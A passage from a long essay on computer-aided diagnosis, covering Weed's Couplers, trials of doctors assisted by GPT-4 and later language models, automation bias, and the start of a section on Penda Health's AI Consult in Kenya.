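False leads are harder to avoid. In the invented practice, 20 patients give the same six answers and two of them have clots. If the doctor tests all 20 for a clot, 18 tests will find nothing. That may be acceptable when the disease is dangerous, but a full-size Coupler produces many more leads. If each of the 440 findings turned up in 5% of patients for reasons unrelated to their pain, an average patient would have 22 misleading positives. Each would put at least one condition on the list or add to the evidence for one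 already there.

Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, spent about twenty years trying to make computers useful in diagnosis before giving up in the 1980s. Kassirer, who had not seen Weed's software, told Gaither that diagnostic programs sometimes remind doctors of things they have forgotten, but can also lead them to chase unlikely diagnoses and order unnecessary tests. A commenter on the Weeds' essay recalled a neurologist's remark that a list of possible diagnoses is "a list of wrong answers". The commenter argued that doctors with such a list still have the difficult part to do, because they usually have to decide on limited data.

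The Weeds did not think the list was enough. But a longer list makes the second stage harder, and Weed had nothing like the de Dombal program's probabilities to help people with it.

### Formulas against experts

Weed's distrust of clinical judgement drew on research in psychology. Since the 1950s the American psychologist Paul Meehl and others had compared experts' predictions and diagnoses with those produced from the same facts by a fixed procedure, such as a weighted sum. On The Health Care Blog, the Weeds report that the fixed procedure usually does as well as the expert or better. They cite a 1996 review by William Grove and Meehl, who called the mind a "relatively inefficient device" for selecting, retaining and handling information.

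Weed took an explanation of why people resist such aids from Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist. In the passage Weed quoted in 1997, Dawes argues that we find it hard to accept that we should take precautions against ourselves, and that relying on an expert gives people a way to justify a difficult choice. The Weeds also cite Dawes for the finding that many experts who receive the procedure's answer and try to improve on it do worse than if they had followed it. In the accuracy formula for an assisted clinician, these experts' *a* is too low because they reject too many correct answers.

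This research supports Weed's view that doctors combine facts unreliably, but it doesn't obviously support the Coupler. The successful procedures combine the facts into a single answer. The Coupler gives people the matched findings to combine by judgement, which the research found they do worse than the procedures. De Dombal's program for abdominal pain was much closer to what Meehl had in mind. On its strongest reading, the research supports letting the procedure decide.

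Weed stopped short because he thought decisions depend on the patient's values. That is a good reason when the decision is whether to have an operation, but it is much less convincing for a diagnosis, because whether a woman has a clot in her lung does not depend on her values. Her values affect how much testing she will accept and what she wants done about the result. Weed's two stages would be easier to defend if he had let the computer estimate the probability of each diagnosis and kept people in charge of what to do next. The Weeds avoided this because they thought population statistics hide what is particular about each patient.

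They also acknowledged contrary research, which finds that people have impressive instinctive judgement in some settings, including medicine. They replied that practising doctors rarely work in good conditions for judgement. A scientist chooses a problem and can study it for months, whereas a doctor has a few minutes with whoever comes in next.

### Patients as the main decision makers

Weed wanted above all to equip patients. He compared medicine to travel. Travellers cross a country using maps and road signs, and they call on pilots and mechanics for particular jobs, but nobody expects them to pay for advice from someone with four years of postgraduate geography. He thought patients should likewise find their own route with Couplers and their own medical records, and call on professionals for what they cannot do themselves, such as feeling their own spleen or replacing their own hip.

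On The Health Care Blog, the Weeds make the argument in more detail for chronic disease. They compare the patient to a driver and the doctor to a passenger, who may know the road better but can't guide a blindfolded driver. A person with diabetes has to live with the treatment and find the resolve to keep to it. Her blood sugar depends on her diet, exercise, moods and infections as well as on insulin, so she also knows things that no doctor does. With a good record and suitable software, she can see which changes work for her.

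The Weeds described two ways the patient's role might develop. In one, patients use the software but still rely on experienced practitioners, who know from earlier patients how a disease and its treatment tend to go and whose experience no software captures. In the other, patients take responsibility for the decisions after talking them over with people they trust, perhaps other patients they met online. The Weeds preferred the second, which they thought most applicable to chronic disease, and wanted schools to prepare children for it. Gaither points out that some patients will be too sick or too uninterested to fill in a Coupler, and the argument about the driver doesn't apply to someone who arrives at a hospital unconscious.

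Under Weed's proposal, professionals would have a narrower job. He thought society could bypass much of its expensive medical education by building knowledge and medical logic into the tools. People could be licensed to perform a specific procedure if they proved highly skilled at it and accepted scrutiny, rather than by passing examinations in memorised facts. Doctors would no longer have to pretend to be a "total physician".

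*Medicine in Denial*, the Weeds' 2011 book, describes how putting knowledge in tools would change a visit, in a passage quoted in the geriatrician Leslie Kernisan's review on The Health Care Blog. At present, doctors start a visit as they please and are then expected to follow standard guidelines when they choose a treatment. The Weeds wanted the reverse, with care "highly standardized at the front end" and individualized at the end. A computer would match the patient's data with medical knowledge before any practitioner applied their own judgment.

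Weed's approach is very different from that of Engelbart, who wanted to keep room for hunches and counted training among the means that extend a person's abilities. In Weed's clinic, the doctor's first hunch doesn't count until the questionnaire is complete, and software replaces much of the doctor's training.

In July 2002, Jack quoted Gaither's description of the Coupler in *augmented medical diagnosis*, a message to a discussion list on Engelbart's website, and asked, "Now, is that an augmentation system, or what?" Jack had helped build a medical expert system in the 1980s and had come across Weed's software while studying the competition. The answer depends on whether one considers the patient or the doctor. The Coupler augments the patient by Engelbart's definition, because it lets the patient understand and weigh things that used to need a doctor. It takes over choosing questions and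 listing diagnoses from the doctor, who keeps a share of the final decision.

Couplers will sometimes contain errors or omit a diagnosis, and Weed only partly addressed how people would notice. A doctor trained in the old way might spot a gap from memory, but a workforce trained mainly in procedures would find this harder. Weed wanted every clinic to collect the same data and record its reasoning, so that researchers could trace which steps led to which outcomes and correct the software for everyone. That could work for common problems, which provide many cases to learn from, but it would be slow for rare ones and too late for the first patients affected.

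Many doctors disliked the idea. Weed and his son published a longer version of their argument on the *BMJ*'s website in 1999, and Leopold Reinecke, a radiation oncologist in Johannesburg, replied that it would be "a black day indeed" if people accepted it. He objected to treating the brain as inferior to a machine that people had made, and asked how a computer could care for anyone. Weed's manner also hurt his case. Donald Lindberg, the director of the National Library of Medicine, admired the problem-oriented record but told Gaither that among doctors Weed "was his own worst enemy".

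Kernisan was much more sympathetic. She accepted that doctors ask too few questions and do a poor job of matching the answers to medical knowledge, and she liked the idea of her older patients completing a thorough questionnaire about their falls before she saw them. But she doubted that they could do it without help. Someone with heart failure, coronary disease and lung disease who becomes short of breath would need a much longer questionnaire than a healthy young adult with the same symptom, and she wished the Weeds had included a sample.

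### A practice built around Couplers

Charles Burger, a primary care doctor, organised a practice around the software in Bangor, Maine, where Weed had started reforming residents' notes in the 1950s. *Building Teams in Primary Care* (Bodenheimer, 2007) reports that the practice had two doctors, a nurse practitioner, a nurse and about 5,500 patients. Patients chose the questionnaire for their symptom and entered their own histories, either at home over the internet or on a computer in the waiting room. The answers were on the screen when the clinician came into the room. Patients left with a printed copy of the visit note, and in the practice's own survey 85% said they read it at home.

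Burger's "triage coupler" gave the software a larger role. When a patient phoned, a receptionist used its questions to determine how soon the patient needed to come in, whom to see and whether to have a test first. Someone with chest pain, nausea and vomiting might go straight to hospital by ambulance, and someone who had coughed for a month might have an X-ray before the visit. For a few simple problems, such as an uncomplicated urinary infection in a woman, the software included a standard treatment, and staff consulted a clinician only when in doubt. This went beyond Weed's first stage, because the treatment for those problems was already set by a protocol.

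Receptionists trained for about six weeks before taking calls, compared with about two hours in many practices. Burger also trained medical assistants to do parts of the physical examination, as Weed's plan for narrow skills would suggest. The assistants did this well, but some patients preferred a clinician to examine them.

Bodenheimer reports that the practice scored among the highest in the state for patient satisfaction and clinical outcomes. The Couplers may not be the only reason, because the practice also offered same-day appointments, had 3.4 support staff per clinician, gave people with chronic diseases 40-minute sessions with the nurse, and had a leader whom Bodenheimer thought essential to its success. Burger had also chosen the software because he believed in it.

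Receptionists were still using Couplers on the phone when the physician Andrew Schutzbank visited several years later, which is some evidence that staff and patients found the arrangement useful. Schutzbank (2016), in *Martin's Point Health Care, Evergreen Woods Practice, Bangor, ME*, calls the software the practice's "informational backbone". He thought it saved time for doctors and patients and avoided unnecessary visits, though he did not measure either. He also noted that Martin's Point, the practice's parent organisation, had funded time for staff to plan and manage instead of seeing patients. Most practices paid by the visit don't have that time.

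Robert Weaver, a sociologist at Youngstown State University in Ohio, surveyed patients at a primary care clinic that used the software. Most liked reading the findings and taking a copy home, but some said that the questions took too long or that they missed talking to the doctor.

One small test, at a veterans' hospital in Tampa, Florida, looked at patients' health. For seven months, 38 patients, most in their 70s and 80s, used the diabetes management Coupler with help from a secretary or pharmacist. They improved on seven of eight standards of diabetes care, while patients who did not use it improved on one. A group that small can improve by chance, and regular sessions with a helper may have benefited them regardless of the software. The hospital decided not to adopt it.

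### The military trial

By 2002 the US Department of Defense was PKC's biggest customer, with contracts worth about $8 million a year. It was considering Couplers for a new electronic records system for troops, their families and veterans, and Congress ordered an evaluation. *A randomized outpatient trial of a decision-support information technology tool* (Apkon, Mattera and Lin, 2005) reports the results from an Army hospital's clinics at Fort Knox, Kentucky, and a Navy clinic at Mayport, Florida.

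Apkon and colleagues randomly assigned adults with booked appointments to use a Coupler before the visit or to have usual care. Coupler patients had 30 minutes set aside to enter their histories with a coordinator's help. They used the Coupler for their complaint, or a general history and screening Coupler if none fitted. The clinician could add information and then read the list of options. The researchers used 24 process measures to identify "opportunities", occasions when a patient was due for evidence-based care, and counted how many the clinicians met.

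| | Coupler | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 936 | 966 |
| Opportunities for recommended care | 2,374 | 2,265 |
| All opportunities met | 33.9% | 30.7% |
| Screening and prevention met | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| Acute and chronic care met | 27.7% | 32.6% |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance (P = .12). After adjustment for age, sex, type of visit and other factors, the odds of meeting an opportunity were 14% higher with a Coupler, but the data were compatible with anything from 5% lower to 38% higher. The gain in screening and prevention was statistically significant and came mostly from advice on diet and exercise. The drop in acute and chronic care was not significant. Patients who used Couplers also used $71 more in laboratory and pharmacy services over the next 60 days, on the researchers' measure. Some of this extra use may have come from following false leads, as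 Kassirer feared, and some may have been useful, since these patients were more likely to get treatment for high blood pressure.

Three-quarters of clinicians agreed that the Coupler gave high-quality information, but 70% disagreed that it helped their decisions and 83% disagreed that it took an acceptable amount of time. These answers are hard to reconcile with Weed's belief that doctors decide badly mainly because they lack the right information at the right moment. Either these clinicians already knew most of the information the Coupler gave, or they could not use it in the time they had.

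The trial tested only part of what Weed claimed. Judging by the percentages in the table, nearly nine in ten of the opportunities concerned screening or prevention. A Coupler for chest pain is meant to stop doctors from overlooking a diagnosis, and counting whether patients received advice on exercise does not test that. The trial is better evidence about whether the software improves routine care in general, which is what the military intended to use it for.

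The Weeds did not discuss the trial in their reply to Krall. Judging from their other writing, they would probably have answered that it added a new tool to an unreformed visit. The doctors had trained in the usual way and could ignore the list. In the 1997 article, Weed compared partial reform to tinkering with the railways when the real gain came from aeroplanes. The Weeds could also have cited the usual-care group, in which clinicians met fewer than a third of the opportunities for recommended care, as support for Weed's claims about unaided practice.

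That last point is strong, but the clinicians who had the software still missed two-thirds of the opportunities. If Couplers work only after a clinic has changed its records, its staffing and its doctors' habits, their supporters can explain away any disappointing trial, as supporters of the problem-oriented record did in the 1970s. Researchers could still test the claim by choosing clinics at random to reorganise as Burger's did, then comparing their missed diagnoses and their patients' health with those of clinics left unchanged.

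## Trials of doctors using language models on written cases

A Coupler needed answers to a fixed questionnaire, and INTERNIST-I needed a clinician to translate each case into its vocabulary. A large language model accepts ordinary prose, so a doctor can paste in a page of notes and quickly get a list of possible diagnoses. Researchers can also give a model and a doctor the same written case, which makes it easy to compare the clinician alone, the assisted clinician and the AI alone. Several groups have made such comparisons since late 2023, nearly always with vignettes.

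### Fifty doctors and GPT-4

Many later trials respond to the one reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). It took place in December 2023 with 50 American physicians, a randomly chosen half of whom had ChatGPT running GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal reference sources, and everyone had an hour for up to six cases.

The cases came from the set of 105 that Berner and colleagues used in 1994 to test QMR and three similar programs. Nobody has published them, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. The researchers updated the laboratory values and replaced phrases that would give a diagnosis away, changing "livedo reticularis", for example, to a "purple, red, lacy rash".

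Graders who did not know which group an answer came from marked it out of 19:

| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support each one | 6 |
| Findings that count against each one | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps, such as tests | 2 |

Twelve of the 19 points are for writing out evidence. Suppose a doctor lists three plausible diagnoses, picks the right one and orders the right tests, but writes down supporting findings only for her first choice. She scores 9, or 47%. An answer that gives all the evidence correctly but settles on a plausible, second-best diagnosis scores 18, or 95%. The scheme rewards careful reasoning, which Goh and colleagues wanted to measure, but it also favours a program that can write at length with no effort.

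Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and doctors without it had 74%. The adjusted difference was 2 points, and the data were compatible with anything from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. It scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, but that estimate comes from only 18 answers, and the difference could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

Doctors using GPT-4 scored 76%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Every surviving transcript from the GPT-4 group contains a conversation, so the doctors did use it. But the researchers had refined a prompt for the GPT-4-alone runs that included the whole case and all the questions, while the doctors chose what to type and had no training. Fourteen of the 50 doctors had used a language model at most once before. The doctors may have asked poor questions, or they may have received good answers and not believed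 them. Goh and colleagues favoured the explanation about prompts, but their trial could not separate the two.

### Decisions without a single right answer

In a larger trial, the same group tested treatment and other management decisions. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 physicians up to five cases, again with or without GPT-4. They illustrated such decisions with a two-centimetre lump found by chance in a patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may be best for someone unlikely to come back, a later biopsy for someone with a reliable clinic, a scan for someone who wants to avoid a procedure, and monitoring alone for someone who does not have long to live.

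For each case, a panel of five experts agreed on a list of all the reasonable answers, and doctors earned points for each one they gave. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and doctors without it scored 35.7%, a gain of 6.5 points after adjustment. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The scores look low because nobody was likely to give every answer on the list.

Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Goh and colleagues suggest that talking to the model may have made doctors pause and think more about the patient's circumstances. GPT-4 may also have raised scores by leading doctors to write more, since language models write long answers and wrong answers lost no points.

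Weed wanted to keep software out of this stage of care because the choice depends on what the patient values. The trial does not really test his view, because it used written cases rather than real patients and experts had decided in advance which answers were good.

### Newer models on the same cases

GPT-4 came out in 2023, and its results are now mainly of historical interest. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the cases from both trials to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024 that works through a problem in steps before it answers. They compared it with the original results, using median scores:

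| | Diagnosis cases | Management cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 74% | 34% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 89% |

GPT-4 left little room for improvement on the diagnosis cases, and the difference between the two models there could easily be due to chance. The difference was much larger on the management cases, where within two years the AI alone went from roughly the level of the doctors it was assisting to more than twice their score. Different physicians graded the new answers, but differences in how strictly they marked are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points.

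Brodeur and colleagues also used the records of 76 real patients at a Boston emergency department. A related model, o1, and two attending physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three moments, and other physicians rated the lists without knowing their source. At the first assessment by a nurse, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, against 55% and 50% for the physicians. The gap had narrowed by the time patients were admitted to a ward, when o1 scored 82% and the physicians 79% and 70%. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the study but pointed out that it tested second opinions rather than decisions made while a patient waits.

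No doctor used o1-preview or o1 in these experiments, so the results don't show how much of the models' improvement would have carried over to doctors using them. In the trial on diagnosis, doctors who used GPT-4 gained almost none of its advantage.

### Asking the doctor and the AI separately

If doctors had done badly with GPT-4 because they questioned it badly, a better-designed conversation should help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* with 70 physicians, using the same six diagnosis cases and the same marking scheme. They used a long set of instructions, rather than retraining, to make GPT-4 analyse the case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and then discuss the differences.

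The researchers randomly assigned sessions of up to five doctors to answer either before or after seeing the AI's suggestions. In the doctor-first sessions, doctors worked out their own answers with ordinary resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. In the AI-first sessions, they pasted in the case, read the AI's five diagnoses and seven suggested next steps, and then wrote their own answers.

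For example, a physician in the doctor-first group might get the case of a breathless patient whose chest pain gets sharper when she breathes in. The physician lists a strained muscle, angina and pneumonia. The AI then gives its own list, with a clot in the lung at the top. A table then shows, for each diagnosis, whether the doctor, the AI or both proposed it, and which findings support or contradict it. The physician can argue with the AI about any row and must then keep or change the original answers.

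The doctor-first order makes doctors commit to a view before seeing the AI's. A physician who has already written "strained muscle" can notice the disagreement over the clot, while one who reads the AI's list first may never form an independent opinion. In the AI-first order, only the AI's view was recorded in advance, and the comparison table was optional.

| Arrangement | Mean score |
|---|---|
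| Ordinary resources only | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors who used the AI, in either order, scored higher than those with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored highest, but its lead over the assisted doctors was not statistically significant. With only 30 answers from the AI alone, a modest difference would have been hard to detect.

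The 75% is the score for the answers that doctor-first physicians gave before seeing the AI, not the score of a separate control group. Their gain of 7 points could therefore include some benefit from looking at the case again. This is less of a concern than usual because the doctors without GPT-4 in the 2023 trial scored almost the same on the same cases.

The two opinions were not fully independent either. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 14 of 29 doctor-first cases, but in only one of 29 AI-first cases. Everett and colleagues had told the model to ignore the doctor's answers during its own analysis, but concluded that those answers still influenced it. A second opinion is much less useful if it copies the first. A developer could prevent this by sending the model the case alone and adding the doctor's answers only after it has replied.

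AI-first physicians also scored about 9 percentage points higher than doctor-first physicians on the final diagnosis and next steps, the four marks that matter most to a patient. This counts against the idea that doctors should always form their own view first. But when the AI is right far more often than the doctor, any arrangement that makes doctors follow it more closely will raise their average score. Doctor-first physicians might have done better than AI-first physicians on a set of cases where the AI did badly.

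Everett and colleagues attribute the gains to the redesigned conversation, because GPT-4 alone scored about as well in their study as in the earlier one. This is plausible, though the new instructions were only one of the changes. A facilitator showed every participant how to paste in the whole case, and only six of the 70 had never used generative AI. Much of the improvement may have come simply from each doctor seeing a full answer to the full question.

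### Kidney, skin and joint cases

Some trials published in 2026 used newer systems. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 with 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. The doctors listed up to three diagnoses for each difficult case, and the 53 in the AI group then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise their answers. The AI group's final lists included the right diagnosis in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

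In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Doctors corrected themselves in 85 of those cases and stayed wrong in the other 93. Bad prompting cannot explain these 93 errors, because nobody had to write a prompt. Bentegeac and colleagues describe the problem as a failure of uptake. The control group had no other reference sources, so the 20-point gain is probably larger than it would be in a hospital.

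Dermatologists did better at taking advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

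Chanda and colleagues' counts also imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, about five points more than the assisted doctors. The doctors were wrong in 67 of the cases CORA got right, and right in 31 of the 92 it got wrong. In the accuracy formula, *a* is therefore about 0.90 and *r* about 0.34.

Not every trial found a gain. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on a trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use. In the trial, 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, worked on three cases of uncommon diseases. Their first choice was right in 33.3% of cases with the system and 35.0% without it. At least one of their three diagnoses was right in 49.2% of cases with the system and 39.2% without it, a difference that could be chance. Doctors with Prof.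 Valmed took 94 seconds per case, and the others took 206.

The system's first choice was right 33.3% of the time, no better than the doctors it was helping. The trial used only three cases, all rare diseases, so that figure is weak evidence of how Prof. Valmed would do in an ordinary clinic. Doctors using the system did save time, but they were overconfident, rating their confidence at 57% on average when their accuracy was 33%.

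The rheumatology and kidney trials also cast some doubt on studies that compare doctors only with themselves. In the rheumatology trial, the Valmed group's first choice was right in 22% of cases before they consulted the system and 33% afterwards, a gain of 11 points, but the control group scored 35%. In the kidney trial, the AI group was right in 25% of cases before it saw the advice, against 37% for the control group. Doctors who know that help is coming may put less effort into their first attempt. CORA's gain of 12 points comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so it may be an overestimate.

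Two trials of somewhat older models found that access to a model helped doctors. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* reports that access to GPT-4o significantly improved the performance of 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands on standard vignettes. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all 60 participants had already trained in using AI, and Bentegeac and colleagues quote the results as 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without. Because both groups had the training, the trial shows only that access helped trained doctors. Bentegeac and colleagues take the results as a sign that training matters, but showing that would require an untrained group.

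### Following wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial in Pakistan, doctors scored about 12 points lower on average, before adjustment, when the advice contained planted errors on half the cases. If both groups did equally well on the cases with good advice, the errors lowered scores by about 23 points on the other half.

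A sceptic can accept those numbers but dispute that they show automation bias, which means people are less careful because the source is a machine. Bad information leads to worse decisions whether it comes from a computer, a textbook or a colleague. To show automation bias, the trial would have needed another group that received the same wrong advice attributed to a human consultant. Whatever the cause, the trial does show that leaving doctors free to ignore the advice, or to check it against their usual sources, did not prevent the harm.

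A Spanish experiment came closer to separating automation bias from ordinary mistakes. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had an AI assistant generate diagnoses in every consultation but showed them to the doctor in only some. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 56% of consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion and 39% of those where it was hidden. Hard cases mislead doctors and computers in the same direction, so much of the apparent deference would have happened without the suggestion. The remaining 17-point difference may be automation bias, but it was not statistically significant.

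CORA's results show more directly when doctors give in. There were 48 decisions in which the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of them. The outcome depended heavily on the citations:

| | Doctor thought a citation supported CORA | Doctor thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong at first: doctor accepted the correction | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
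| CORA wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The standard suggestion for making language models safer is to have them cite sources that a reader can check. The doctors in this study did read the sources, and they were more likely to give up a right answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. But Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so doctors already inclined to believe CORA may have read its sources more generously, despite being told to judge them separately from its answers.

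A warning about the particular case seems more useful than a general one. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on tests, plus a traffic light and a score for each piece of advice, calculated from ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. Unlike general scepticism, an accurate signal that varies from case to case can raise *r* without lowering *a*. However, the doctor then relies on four models instead of one, and their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

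A further worry, specific to language models, is that they express wrong answers as fluently as right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

### When combining helps

Placed side by side, the trials look like this. The Everett row gives the AI-first and doctor-first scores.

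| Trial and system | Doctors without it | Doctors with it | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, diagnosis, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh, management, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett, customised GPT-4 | 75% | 85% and 82% | 87% |
| Bentegeac, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda, CORA | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Rheumatology, Prof. Valmed | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The percentages measure different things in different rows, so they are comparable only within a row. Doctors usually did better with the AI than without it, so Friedman's theorem held in those trials. Doctors using the AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in any row.

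Research outside medicine gives reason to expect this. A 2024 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments in many fields. Like their larger 2026 study of generative AI, it found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. The combination also did worse on tasks that involved making decisions than on those that involved creating something. A doctor choosing a diagnosis with the help of a stronger AI is in the unfavourable position on both counts.

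The medical evidence on its own is thinner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found only ten that qualified. Taken together, the two that reported combined scores for diagnosis and management showed that people working with a model scored 4.9 points higher than people alone. But Wang and colleagues estimated that the result of a new study would probably fall anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better. They found no overall saving in time, and factual errors in roughly 26% to 36% of the documentation that people produced with a model. In studies that also tested the model alone, people working with a model did not consistently outperform it.

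Yet a doctor and a model working together could score well above either alone. In the dermatology study, either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right in 692 of the 736 decisions. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have scored 94%, compared with 87.5% for CORA and 82.6% for the doctors who used it. About half of CORA's 92 errors were on questions the doctor had got right, so the doctors had knowledge to contribute, but they mostly lacked a reliable way of telling when to use it.

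Explanations may help doctors judge a model's advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 101 American radiologists worked on 20 cases, randomly assigned to have no AI or one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4. A bare diagnosis improved accuracy by 5 percentage points and a list of five ranked diagnoses by 2.5, though either gain could be due to chance. Step-by-step reasoning improved it by 12.2 points. Radiologists can check each step against what they know, which may help them catch mistakes. But the step-by-step answers were also right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the bare diagnoses and 13 for the top item on the lists, so some of the gain may have come from better advice.

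The weak result for ranked lists matters because QMR and the Couplers gave their users lists, and Bentegeac and colleagues also suggest treating a model's output as an index of possible diagnoses for the doctor to verify. But Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 vignettes and found that they consistently did worst at listing the possible diagnoses and better at the final diagnosis and management. If this holds up, the older division of labour, in which the computer lists the options and the person decides, does not match what the newer systems are good at.

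### What a written case leaves out

A written case gives the doctor and the AI what Weed would have called a completed data base, with the irrelevant remarks left out. In the British study of abdominal pain, much of the improvement came from the standard form for collecting findings. A trial using written cases would have missed that improvement, because every participant would have had the same complete findings.

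Participants also know that the case has an answer, that it is probably difficult and that the important facts are on the page. A doctor in a clinic does not know these things and has to notice the one patient with a dangerous illness among dozens with minor ones. A system that does well on hard cases may still cause trouble in a clinic by suggesting rare diseases for common complaints, and trials that consist entirely of hard cases cannot measure how often that happens. Most of the trials also used very few cases. The three trials on the old Berner cases used the same six, so any peculiarity in those six affects all three.

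Cusacovich and colleagues removed some of these limits by making doctors collect the facts. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model, which answered only what the doctor asked. In some of them, an AI assistant listened and suggested possible diagnoses, further questions and parts of the examination, so it helped with the first of the four steps of care as well as the second. The doctor's final three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of the consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it. Those with the assistant took 10.7% longer.

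That gain came under more realistic conditions, but it is small and hard to rely on. The doctors could not look anything up, a simulated patient may have been easier for the assistant to follow than a real one, and one author works for the company that makes the assistant.

Vignettes also cannot show whether anyone's health improves. A higher score does not lead to a better outcome if the patient would have recovered anyway, does not take the medicine or cannot get the test. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, found 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,048 used data from real patients, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. Language models outperformed people in a third of the head-to-head comparisons, and the result depended strongly on how realistic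 the task was and how much training the people had.

In one of the few large trials with patients, held in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, advice from a language model did not significantly reduce treatment failures (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

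## AI Consult in Kenyan primary care clinics

AI Consult, the assistant in the Kenyan trial, belongs to Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes independently with a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Officers treat everything from infants' fevers to high blood pressure, often with no senior colleague to ask. They may therefore gain more from good advice than the specialists in some vignette trials.

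### From a button to a running check

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2019 and 2020, before it used language models, Penda added decision trees for some common conditions to its electronic record. Within a year, staff followed the guidelines more than 90% of the time, against a national baseline of 40%, though other quality work was also under way. But the trees covered too few of the problems that officers see in a day.

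The first AI Consult, which Penda introduced in February 2024, could respond to any case. An officer clicked a button, chose a type of feedback and read the model's comments on the notes so far. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that officers used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, although use rose from 4% to 47% in that time. In interviews, officers said they skipped it when a case looked familiar. Slow internet and advice that didn't fit Kenya, such as drugs they could not get there, also put them off. It was what the Office of Technology Assessment in 1977 called a passive system, and it did little for officers who had overlooked something and so saw no reason to ask.

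For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which officers had used the button. In 62% of them, the officer changed nothing in response. The officer's first note contained a safety problem in 547 visits, and the officer fixed it at least partly with the model's help in 118 of those (22%). The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and that advice appeared at least partly in the final note in 67 of those (58%).

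This gap may owe more to officers' reluctance to revise their plans than to a preference for bad advice. When Agweyu and colleagues reviewed the 37 most serious cases, they found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer "follows" such advice by doing nothing, while following good advice on an unsafe plan requires changing it.

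Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that officers no longer had to ask. It now works like this:

1. The officer types in a field of the record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the drugs, and moves on to another field.
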